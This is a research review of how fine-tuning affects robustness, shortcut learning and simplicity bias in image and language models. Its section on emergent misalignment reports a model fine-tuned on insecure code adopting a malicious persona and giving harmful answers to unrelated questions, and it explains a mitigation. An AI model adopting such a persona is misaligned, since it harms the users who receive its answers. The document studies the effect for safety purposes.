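Fine-tuning a model on a narrower dataset can weaken a preference it acquired in pretraining, such as GPT-3's preference for sentiment over punctuation. Most of the evidence comes from tests of image networks' accuracy on out-of-distribution pictures. Low accuracy on these tests can result from reliance on shortcuts or from any other reason a network might fail on unusual images.

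### How a new output layer distorts old features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image network. Both usually start by giving the network a new output layer, the part that turns features into answers. Linear probing trains only this layer, while full fine-tuning trains the whole network. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 82.9% for linear probing, but it averaged 59.3% on ten out-of-distribution tests, compared with 66.2% for linear probing.

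The new output layer starts with random values or zeros, far from the values it needs, and in full fine-tuning the features change while it learns. Gradient descent changes the features only along directions of the input space that occur in the fine-tuning data. Along other directions the features don't change, and the output layer no longer matches them.

For example, suppose an input consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the correct answer is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The pretrained network computes one feature, *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the output layer multiplies it by a number *v*. In all the fine-tuning data, *x*₂ is zero.

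- With linear probing, only *v* can change. It ends at 2, and the network is right for every input.
- With full fine-tuning from *v* = 0, both *v* and the feature's weight on *x*₁ grow until their product is 2. With very small steps, *v* ends at about 1.25 and the weight on *x*₁ at about 1.60. The weight on *x*₂ is still 1, because no training example gave gradient descent a reason to change it.

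The fine-tuned network computes 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂. It gets every training example right, but when *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. Fine-tuning preserves the pretrained weight on *x*₂, as it would in Cohen-Wang's single-layer classifier, but a second layer rescales it, so the network's behavior still changes.

Kumar and colleagues prove their theorem for infinitely small steps, so the loss of robustness doesn't depend on large early steps. Stopping early doesn't prevent it either. Even when they used the out-of-distribution test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

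The proposed remedy is to train the output layer first and then the whole network. In the example, *v* is already 2 when the second stage begins, so the error is zero and the weights don't change. In the experiments, this method had the highest average accuracy on both kinds of test, 85.7% and 68.9%. On a set of animal photographs, it moved the features about a seventeenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

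The direct evidence for distortion is less striking. On those photographs, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of animal only about 13% further than those of unfamiliar kinds. The theory also doesn't involve shortcuts or a preference for simple functions, so a network can lose robustness this way without its simplicity bias changing.

### Robustness that peaks partway through

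In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked effective robustness, the out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts, epoch by epoch. They fine-tuned networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 after pretraining on up to 300 million images. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then shrank. By the end of fine-tuning, it was gone on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. Networks trained from random parameters never had significant effective robustness.

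The networks' out-of-distribution accuracy was still rising while their effective robustness fell, meaning they were losing their advantage on unusual images over other networks with the same ordinary accuracy. At its peak, this advantage was real but small. One network recognized 237 of the images that no standard model got right, or about 10% of them.

Forgetting doesn't seem to be enough to explain why networks lose effective robustness during fine-tuning. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while learning CIFAR-10. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but the network kept no more of its effective robustness than it did without them.

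### Averaging the weights before and after

CLIP can classify images without any fine-tuning by comparing them with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned it on ImageNet and then averaged each parameter with its original value:

new weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights.

These are the accuracies of a large CLIP model, with α at 0.5 for the average:

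| Test images | Original | Fine-tuned | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifted tests | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

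Fine-tuning improved accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and reduced it on the other four distribution-shift tests. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned models produced a model that did better than either on every test and takes no more compute to run.

These results also suggest that an untrained output layer doesn't cause all the damage. Wortsman and colleagues built the output layer from CLIP's own captions, so it worked well from the start, but full fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on the shifted tests by 4.8 points.

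It isn't fully clear why averaging works. Averaging two networks trained separately from random parameters usually gives a result no better than an untrained network. But fine-tuning starts from the original CLIP's parameters, and accuracy stays high for any weighted average of the original and fine-tuned models. The two models also make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the output layer, the original model was more confident on most of the shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ordinary images, so the average tended to follow whichever model was better on each kind.

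A developer who checks only ordinary accuracy could easily miss the loss of robustness. In a smaller CLIP model, two fine-tuning learning rates that differed tenfold gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy on the shifted tests differed by as much as 8 points.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses the same averaging on math problems to combine the varied answers of an early fine-tuning checkpoint with the accuracy of a later one. It addresses a loss of variety in answers during fine-tuning rather than a loss of robustness, so it provides little evidence about shortcuts.

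### Does fine-tuning add shortcuts?

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested reliance on shortcuts more directly in *StarFT*. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on Waterbirds, which it had never trained on. Worst-group accuracy was 25.9% before fine-tuning and 27.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. It fell to 21.5% with FLYP, which keeps CLIP's image-and-caption pretraining objective during fine-tuning. Yet FLYP did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted versions of ImageNet, so a method can preserve general robustness and still make a model rely more on the background. But the original model also did badly on the worst group, so it had little robustness to this shortcut for fine-tuning to undo.

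StarFT uses a language model to generate cues that might mislead an image classifier, such as "in the mountains", and adds them to the captions. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the fine-tuned model if its responses to these captions drift from those of the original CLIP. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 40.2%, and average accuracy rose from 87.1% to 90.1%.

StarFT may help with other shifts mainly by keeping the model close to the original, rather than by naming the shortcuts. In one comparison on the shifted ImageNet tests, FLYP alone gave 60.6%, captions with random words gave 63.8%, and captions with misleading cues gave 64.2%.

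*TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same principle. Its method penalizes the model when its outputs differ from those of a "teacher", whose weights are an average over all of fine-tuning, including the start. Many earlier methods use a teacher that stays close to the model, so the penalty fades during training. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, a CLIP model's average accuracy was 59.5% before fine-tuning, 57.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 65.5% with TRACER. Training the output layer first gave about 59% to 61%.

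Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also pretrained a small model on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on a task in which 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 were red and 95% of those from 5 to 9 were blue. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on the original digits from 96.8% to 59.0%. Accuracy fell by about 14 points with a penalty on changes to the weights, and by only 0.1 points with a moving-average teacher.

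The original digits are gray, so testing on them measures how much the model forgot, not which cue it follows when color and shape disagree. A model could pass this test and still rely on color whenever it is present. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model replaced its knowledge of shape with a color shortcut, though it looks that way.

### Contaminated data in language-model training

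Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of the examples. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce good answers. They compared this with two methods, DPO and KTO, that learn from both preferred and rejected answers. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the three models:

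| Pattern in the training data | Supervised, 10% | Supervised, 90% | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5% | 10.8% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| The answer is late in the passage | 43.9% | 32.0% | 30.5% | 30.1% |
| The answer contains a certain word | 46.6% | 46.9% | 30.5% | 30.7% |
| The answer to a math problem is from 1 to 5 | 53.8% | 64.3% | 78.7% | 77.9% |

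Under supervised fine-tuning, the first pattern did great harm and the third did none. The models may still have followed the third pattern, because a model can add an unnecessary word to its answer and still be right. Accuracy under supervised fine-tuning was even higher with more of the restricted math problems.

DPO looks steadier than supervised fine-tuning, but that may be because supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate nearly seven times as high and so changed the models more. The comparison is also between two levels of contamination, not with the original models, so it measures the harm from the pattern rather than how much robustness the models lost.

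### Emergent misalignment as a shortcut

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about history or personal problems, an effect called emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that emergent misalignment is a case of shortcut learning.

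The insecure code came from a prompt that asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if a malicious programmer had written it. Each example can therefore teach a model two things: how to write insecure code, and a malicious persona, or character to write as. The model's answers depend on both:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, persona) × P(persona | question),

where the sum runs over all the personas the model might adopt. Fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more probable for every question, not just for questions about code. Suppose its probability on a history question rises from 0.1% to 5%, and it gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. Its contribution to harmful answers then rises from 0.08% to 4%.

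The best evidence for this account is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. Emergent misalignment did not appear when they presented the same insecure code as educational, so the code alone is not enough to cause it.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give a reason to think that the broad solution, being malicious everywhere, is easier to learn than the narrow one. They assume that every example pushes the weights in the same direction for the malicious persona, so the pushes add up. Writing insecure code takes many separate skills, such as leaving a database open to attack or hard-coding a password, and these push the weights in different directions. If the average push for the task is spread evenly over 25 directions, each direction gets only a fifth of the push's total strength.

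Their method, GRASP, uses this difference. It fine-tunes the model once and finds the strongest single direction of change in each set of weights it adapts. Then it fine-tunes the original model again, removing the part of every gradient that points in that direction. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter coding model gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions, or 4.0% by a measure that excludes incoherent answers. With GRASP, both figures were zero, and the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of the tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

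A narrow solution exists and is nearly as good at the task, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reach it. This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach, although the experiment doesn't measure ease. To measure it, researchers would have to train models to each solution separately and compare how much training and how large a change in the weights each one takes. "Be malicious" is also a shorter rule than "be malicious only when writing code", so simplicity bias would favor the broad solution whether "simple" means easy to reach or short to describe, and GRASP can't distinguish between the two.

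Fine-tuning on text that people wrote for ordinary reasons can also shift a model's responses on unrelated topics. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on financial discussions from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning response on unrelated political topics rose from 33.6% to 47.3%. GRASP lowered it to 39.7%, reversing only part of the increase.

### When longer fine-tuning helps

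Longer fine-tuning can also make a model rely less on a shortcut, as it did with word overlap on HANS and the background in Waterbirds.

In both cases the fine-tuning data contain exceptions to the shortcut. Once a model gets most of the ordinary examples right, the exceptions account for much of the remaining loss, so further training pushes the model away from the shortcut. In the example with *x*₁ and *x*₂, no training example has a nonzero *x*₂, so further training can't correct the error. Longer training should therefore help when the data contain enough exceptions for the model to learn a rule from, and do nothing or cause harm when the model's good behavior is on cases missing from the data.

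The insecure-code experiment fits the second half of this prediction. In one version, the researchers used labeled answers to find the persona's direction and blocked it during fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers was 1.0% after one epoch but 9.8% after two. No training example counted against the persona, and the model apparently learned it along other directions.

The quality of the pretrained features matters too. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning a vision transformer. They used DomainNet, which has photographs, sketches and other styles of the same objects, training the model on one image style and testing it on the others. Full fine-tuning averaged 73% accuracy and linear probing 61%. Kumar and colleagues had found the reverse on DomainNet, with 55.5% for full fine-tuning and 79.7% for linear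 probing.

The two studies used different networks. Linear probing has the advantage in Kumar's theorem only if the pretrained features already suit the new images. If they don't, the network has to change them. In Kumar's experiments, full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing out of distribution when the features came from a weaker pretraining method.

In Li's experiments, out-of-distribution accuracy rose and then leveled off, with only a slight decline at the end. But on one dataset, accuracy on adversarial examples (images with tiny changes chosen to fool the network) rose to about 25% early in fine-tuning and then fell to about 10%, so a finding about one kind of robustness may not hold for the other.

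### Larger models have more to lose

Andreassen and colleagues found that larger networks reached a higher peak of effective robustness during fine-tuning, so there was more of it to lose by the end. Kim's results for two sizes of CLIP show something similar. These are average accuracies on four shifted versions of ImageNet:

| CLIP model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | FLYP | StarFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
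| Smaller (ViT-B/16) | 59.5% | 59.1% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | 72.0% | 65.2% | 72.8% | 76.1% |

The larger model lost 6.8 points after ordinary fine-tuning and the smaller one lost only 0.4, but the larger model still scored higher. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues measured a loss of 2.4 points for the smaller size, so the exact figure depends on the training settings. With FLYP or StarFT, neither model lost anything on average.

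The choice of fine-tuning method seems to matter more for larger models. TRACER outperformed training the output layer first by 1.1 points for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50, 4.2 points for the smaller transformer and 11.2 points for the larger one.

In the Llama experiments, the effect of size depended on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, the largest model lost the most accuracy when the preferred response was "no answer" in 90% of the data instead of 10%. Its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 7.0%, while the smallest model's fell from 44.2% to 12.2%. With KTO, the largest model's accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 31.2%, while the middle-sized model's fell from 29.7% to 6.9%.

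## How a model can use fewer shortcuts and still prefer simple hypotheses

A model can rely less on shortcuts without losing its preference for simple functions, because its choice of feature also depends on how much data it has and how hard each feature is for it to learn. Marty and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. They treat training as a search for the shortest message that would give the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. The message describes a model and then supplies whatever the model fails to predict. Apart from the randomness in the labels that no model can predict, its expected length is

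*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*),

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model *p*, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the number of excess bits per example, compared with a perfect predictor.

For a given model, the first term is fixed, and the second grows with the data. When examples are few, the shortest message uses a simple model, even one that is often wrong. As examples accumulate, a more accurate model eventually saves more bits in the second term than its longer description adds to the first.

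This switch can only happen if the complex feature predicts better. In the main synthetic dataset of Shah and colleagues, all 50 features predict the label perfectly, so *D* is zero for each of them and more data doesn't favor switching. Their noisy version is harder for the theory to explain. A linear feature that is right 95% of the time leaves about 0.29 bits per label unexplained, so the networks should switch to the more complex slabs once *N* × 0.29 exceeds the slabs' extra description length. The networks still ignored the slabs, which fits the theory only if that extra length was greater than *N* × 0.29 bits.

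### Measuring what a feature costs

Marty and colleagues estimate *L*(*p*) with prequential coding, the block-by-block method that Lovering and colleagues used to measure how easily a pretrained model learns a feature. The network's early predictions are poor, so encoding the early data takes extra bits. The sum of these extra bits is the description length of the final model.

For example, suppose a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.6 for the next 100, 0.3 for the 100 after that, and 0.1 from then on. The bits above the final rate of 0.1 per label add up to 90 + 50 + 20, so the model's complexity is 160 bits. In this sense, a model is simple if the network learns it from few examples. To measure the complexity of a single feature, the researchers trained networks on data with all the other features shuffled.

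Their test uses pictures of handwritten digits, and the network has to say whether the digit is 5 or higher. Each picture has up to three kinds of clue:

- The shape of the digit is the core feature.
- The digit's color, red or green, depends on the label, but the rule is reversed in one of two "environments". If 75% of the pictures come from one environment, color alone gives the right answer 75% of the time.
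- A column of pixels at the right edge can contain a watermark from a set of patterns that belongs to one environment. A network that has memorized the patterns knows which color rule applies.

In the first experiment, the pictures had no watermark and the shape always gave the right label. Networks relied on color when trained on few pictures and on shape when trained on more.

In the second, the environments were equally common, so color alone was useless. Flipping 15% of the labels limited shape to 85% accuracy, and each environment had 50 watermark patterns. Color and watermark together always predicted the label. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermark as data increased. The watermark rule is accurate in the training environments but useless in a new one, so beyond a certain point more data made the networks less robust.

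Marty and colleagues repeated this with different amounts of noise and numbers of patterns. The predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but real networks switched gradually and used both features for a while.

The prediction is partly built into the measurement, because each feature's description length comes from training the same kind of network on that feature alone. The result shows that we can predict which of two available features a network will use from how quickly it learns each one alone. This is useful, but weaker than showing that networks minimize description length in an absolute sense.

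### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.20 excess bits per example, while the core feature takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.02. With *N* examples, the totals are 100 + 0.20*N* and 1,000 + 0.02*N*. They are equal at 900/0.18 = 5,000 examples, where both come to 1,100 bits. The learner uses the shortcut below that number and the core feature above it.

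Now suppose pretraining shortens the description of the core feature to 280 bits, or the learner counts every bit of model description double. More generally, if *w* is the weight on complexity, the switch comes at *w* times the difference in description length, divided by the difference in excess bits.

| Invented case | Cost of core feature | Weight on complexity | Examples needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
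| Original | 1,000 bits | 1 | 5,000 |
| Cheaper core feature | 280 bits | 1 | 1,000 |
| Stronger bias | 1,000 bits | 2 | 10,000 |
| Both changes | 280 bits | 2 | 2,000 |

The learner in the last row has twice the original's preference for simplicity, but with 3,000 examples it uses the core feature while the original uses the shortcut. Its simplicity weight could rise to 5 before it needed as many examples as the original to use the core feature.

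A stronger simplicity bias on its own makes a model use shortcuts more. A model with a stronger bias can use them less only if the core feature also becomes simpler for it relative to the shortcut, or if the training data grow or contain more exceptions to the shortcut. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, researchers fine-tune models of every size on the same examples, so if larger pretrained models do have a stronger bias, the difference in complexity between the core feature and the shortcut must have shrunk by more than enough to offset it.

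We can't tell from switch points which of these has changed, because halving either the complexity of both features or the weight on complexity moves the switch from 5,000 to 2,500 examples. The same ambiguity affects Wurgaft's finding that the fitted penalty fell as networks got wider.

Pretraining could also make the second switch happen with less data. Suppose a complex but unreliable cue takes 5,000 bits to encode, 4,000 more than the original core feature, and leaves no excess on the training data. The model then switches from the core feature to the cue at 4,000/0.02 = 200,000 examples. If pretraining cuts the encoding lengths to 1,280 bits for the cue and 280 for the core feature, the switch comes at 1,000/0.02 = 50,000 examples. A pretrained model might therefore need less data both to give up the shortcut and to pick up the unreliable cue.

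### Does pretraining make core features cheaper?

Marty and colleagues didn't test this, because all their networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and started from random parameters. In their discussion, they suggest that a pretrained network has already learned some of the structure it needs, so the core feature would take fewer bits. In their cat and dog experiment, Lim and colleagues found that pretraining made the true labels easier to learn than the shortcut. This is consistent with the suggestion, but they measured availability rather than bits.

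Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) made a more direct measurement in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*. They used the same RoBERTa models that Warstadt's group had tested for their preference between grammatical and surface rules. For each of ten tasks, such as labeling parts of speech, they trained a small classifier on the model's unchanged internal representations and calculated the total code length of the labels. The code length fell with more pretraining, mostly within the first 100 million words.

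They then split the total into the bits needed for the labels once the classifier is known and the bits that describe the classifier, which correspond to *L*(*p*). The trend in *L*(*p*) is much less clear. It was usually lowest for networks with random parameters, because a classifier can learn almost nothing from them, which leaves little to describe. With enough pretraining, it began to fall on many tasks but not all. Zhang and colleagues concluded that they needed more evidence before saying anything about accessibility.

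The timing also fits the simple account poorly, because the preferences of Warstadt's models changed most between 1 billion and 30 billion words, long after most of the fall in total code length. The late fall in the classifier's part of the code length might explain this, but the two studies used different features, and neither calculated the code length of a grammatical feature relative to that of the surface feature competing with it.

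There is a theoretical reason to think the drop in description length could be large. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish teaching a model something new from bringing out an ability it already has. If a model can already apply 1,024 different rules and assigns them equal probability, specifying the right one takes only 10 bits, however complicated that rule is, and a few well-chosen examples may be enough to do it.

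The theory also assumes that, given enough data, training finds the best model. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found cases where it doesn't, using parity tasks in which the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. With a fixed number of training steps, more unique examples could make a small transformer less accurate, because it fitted even the training data more slowly. In one comparison, a wider transformer with 30 times as much data and twice as many training steps did worse than a narrower one. Increasing the number of steps in proportion to the data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

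### What the bits count

Bit counts measured this way may not be comparable between models of different sizes. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related sum, the extra bits beyond the final model's loss on its training labels. They proved that, on average, this sum is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters. The theorem requires networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, and a further condition that nobody can check directly.

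The theorem also uses a particular code, which gives short descriptions to parameters that the same training procedure often produces. Parameters that look complicated can therefore have short descriptions if the procedure often produces them. A wider network has a different procedure and so a different code. Donoway and colleagues likewise show that the measured number can change with the training algorithm even when the data and starting parameters are the same.

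The choice of final loss matters a great deal for memorization. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 random yes-or-no labels and eventually memorizes them all. Its predictions on the first pass are guesses, so the labels take 1,000 bits to encode.

- Donoway and colleagues subtract the final loss on new examples. This is still 1 bit per label, so the network has learned 0 bits.
- Yang and colleagues subtract the final loss on the training labels. This is now zero, so the sum is 1,000 bits. (Their theorem excludes memorization this extreme, but the sum still exists.)

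Whether a larger network that memorizes more counts as more complex therefore depends on which loss the researchers subtract. Marty and colleagues subtract the loss on unseen examples, so their complexity estimates leave out most memorized exceptions.

### The choice of code

Sterkenburg (2026) raises a further-reaching philosophical objection in *Solomonoff Induction*, which examines an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and, on the usual reading, gives more weight to shorter ones. No program can carry out this method, but some researchers think neural networks approximate it. Sterkenburg points out that every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which more probable outcomes have shorter descriptions, so any predictor can be said to favor simplicity under some code.

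For instance, someone could invent a code in which "look at the bird" takes 1 bit and "look at the background" takes 1,000 bits. Under that code, a network that relied on the bird would have a simplicity bias, and one that relied on the background would have a complexity bias.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. The standard reply is that changing the language changes the complexity by at most a constant, but that constant depends on the two languages and can be as large as you like for any one object. Sterkenburg accepts that the random-weights experiments found an interesting bias that resembles a popular compression method, but argues that treating it as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". Sterkenburg thinks researchers should instead ask which kinds of data the bias suits.

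Mingard and colleagues address the narrower worry that their result might be an artifact of Lempel-Ziv compression by citing work in which other complexity measures gave similar results. This is a good answer for functions of a few yes-or-no inputs, but it doesn't establish that the measures would agree for a billion-parameter model.

The objection refutes the claim that networks prefer simplicity in an absolute sense. It is much weaker against a claim about simplicity under a code chosen before seeing the result, because such a claim can be tested. Marty's predicted switch points, for example, could have been wrong. But two groups could each choose a reasonable code in advance and still find opposite trends with network size.

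### Simple patterns and frequent patterns

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that networks may be biased toward frequent patterns rather than simple ones. Networks learn the average differences between classes before they learn more complicated statistics, and language models first match how common single words are, then pairs of words, then triples. These patterns are simple, but they may also happen to be unusually frequent in the training data that nature or our collection methods provide.

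Huang and colleagues' utility rule works somewhat like this. It ranks a feature by how frequent its task is and how strong the feature is, with no separate penalty for complexity. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Shah's networks used only the linear feature even though all the features were equally frequent, and networks with random weights favor simple functions before they have seen any data.

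In natural data, rare patterns are often also complex. When a larger model learns an exception to a shortcut, it may be better at learning rare patterns, complex patterns or both, and an ordinary shortcut test can't show which.

### Two measures of the bias in CLIP

Paren lists many competing definitions of a simple feature and expects them to be highly correlated except on specially constructed functions, since all of them reflect how much information it takes to describe the function. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025), a study of CLIP models, gives reason to doubt this. It compares two measures of simplicity bias. The older one gradually blends one image into another and adds up how much the model's output changes along the way. The paper's own measure does this separately for the coarse, slowly varying parts of an image and for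 its fine detail, then divides the model's sensitivity to the coarse parts by its sensitivity to the detail. A high ratio means a strong simplicity bias, assuming that coarse patterns are simple.

They strengthened the bias by replacing the units in CLIP's image networks with smoother ones and fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set of the same kind. The last column gives accuracy on adversarial examples:

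| Image network | Older measure | Coarse-to-fine ratio | CIFAR-10.1 | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original units | 0.31 | 1.59 | 90.2% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50, smoother units | 0.31 | 2.39 | 92.3% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-101, original units | 0.23 | 0.57 | 91.6% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-101, smoother units | 0.24 | 0.85 | 92.3% | 22.7% |

The older measure hardly changed, while the ratio rose by about half. The stronger bias came with slightly better accuracy on the new test set and much worse accuracy on the adversarial images, though neither test measures shortcut use. Whether simplicity bias helps robustness therefore depends on which kind of robustness you test.

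The comparison between the two networks is a bigger problem for claims about size, because the direction of the trend depends on when the bias is measured. Chang and colleagues judged the deeper ResNet-101 to have the stronger bias before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning its ratio was about a third of ResNet-50's.

Which feature counts as simple can also depend on the measure. Texture is an easy shortcut for most image networks, but fine texture such as fur is mostly high-frequency detail, so it counts as complex under the ratio. A network with a stronger simplicity bias by this measure might therefore use fewer texture shortcuts.

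### Conflicts that disappear and conflicts that remain

Larger language models can reach a given loss with a shorter code, and larger pretrained models can make fewer errors from shortcuts. These findings are compatible because the first is about the length of a whole model's description, while the second depends on how much longer a description one feature needs than another. Pretraining may reduce this difference while the preference for short descriptions stays the same or grows. As the number of examples increases, the same preference can also lead a model away from a shortcut and later toward a complex cue that fails elsewhere.

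The disagreement about the effect of size alone remains. If larger networks had a stronger bias and nothing else changed, those trained from random parameters should rely more on shortcuts. But Pham and colleagues found that size made almost no difference on Waterbirds, CelebA or MultiNLI. Either the bias doesn't grow much, or core features also become easier for larger networks to learn, enough to roughly cancel the stronger bias. The theory is consistent with both explanations. It also doesn't directly cover shortcuts in prompts, where the model's parameters don't change, so it can't explain why the largest OPT model followed trigger words more than the smaller ones.

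The watermark test could help separate these possibilities, because the number of patterns is a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the network. Researchers could train networks of several sizes and plot how many extra examples each added pattern requires before the network switches. If that number rose with network size, larger networks would be penalizing this kind of complexity more in practice, and if it fell, they would be penalizing it less. Repeating the test with pretrained networks would show how much of the change comes from pretraining. The results would apply only to memorizing patterns, and another measure of complexity might give a different answer.
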